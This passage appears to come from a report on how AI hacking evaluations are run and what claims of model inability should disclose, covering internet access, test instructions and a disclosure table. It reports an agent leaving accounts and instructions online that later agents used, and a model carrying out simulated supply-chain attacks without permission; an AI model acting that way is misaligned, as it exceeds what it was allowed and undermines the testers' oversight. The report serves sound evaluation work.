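These precautions are reasonable, but a criminal with the same model would have internet access. AISI had allowed access for this reason, and Irregular warns that threat scenarios "lose fidelity" without it. An agent without internet access can't download a missing tool, read the manual for unfamiliar software or look up a known flaw. Of the 100 InterCode challenges, 22 need the internet, and failed connections affected almost all of the hard tasks in the government institutes' joint exercise.

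Suppose a model without internet access solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks, and the logs show that 15 of its failures involved a tool it couldn't download. If internet access would affect only those 15 tasks, the model's score with access would be between 40% and 55%. A report that gave only the 40% would leave out this uncertainty. The testers could narrow the range by installing the missing tools and running the 15 tasks again.

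Open access can also inflate a score, because an agent may find a published solution or another agent's work. In AISI's tests, one agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. This made the task easier and violated the usual statistical assumption that runs are independent. Restricting access would prevent some of these false successes, but also some real ones.

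Instructions create a similar conflict. If testers tell an agent not to manipulate people, an obedient model won't use a method that real attackers use. Testers can't let it manipulate strangers, but they can simulate people for it to manipulate. In simulations, AISI has already tested supply-chain attacks, which spread malicious code through software that others rely on. It found that GPT-6 Astra carried out these attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

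Testers must now justify internet access, which used to be the default in hacking tests. AISI does not see a complete ban as the answer, and is building detailed network controls into its simulated networks to keep the realism that the tests need. These controls could, for example, let an agent download standard tools while blocking messages to strangers.

Restricted access also matters more when agents fail than when they succeed. The successes on the Zero Energy network would be evidence of ability even if the agents had no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, and its failures are harder to interpret without knowing which websites and tools it could reach.

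### What a claim of inability should disclose

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats prompt formats, inference settings and an agent's environment as part of what a test measures. Irregular now plans to document each challenge's set-up, assumptions and parameters with its customers. Readers of published results need much the same information. To judge a claim that a model cannot do something, they need at least the following.

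| What the report should state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model, test date, reasoning setting and active safety filters | A weaker version or a refusal can look like inability |
| Prompts, list of tasks and known faults | The model may have lacked information it needed |
| Scaffold, tools and internet access | An attacker may have better ones |
| Token and turn limits, with scores at several budgets | If the score is still rising at the limit, a larger budget would probably raise it further |
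| Number of attempts and scoring rule | An attacker who can retry needs only one success |
| Who worked on elicitation, for how long, and what they tried without success | A failure after little effort is weak evidence |
| Why the failed runs failed | Refusals, faults and exhausted budgets don't show a lack of ability |
| Which attackers the claim covers, the safety margin and when the claim expires | Nobody can check a claim without limits |

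Developers have good reasons to withhold some of these details, such as a prompt that reliably produces working exploits. They can show the withheld details to an outside reviewer, and the public report can state which conclusions depend on them. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its report has a table listing each key assumption beside the OpenAI assurance that supports it, and notes that some of the information behind the 20-hour limit is confidential.
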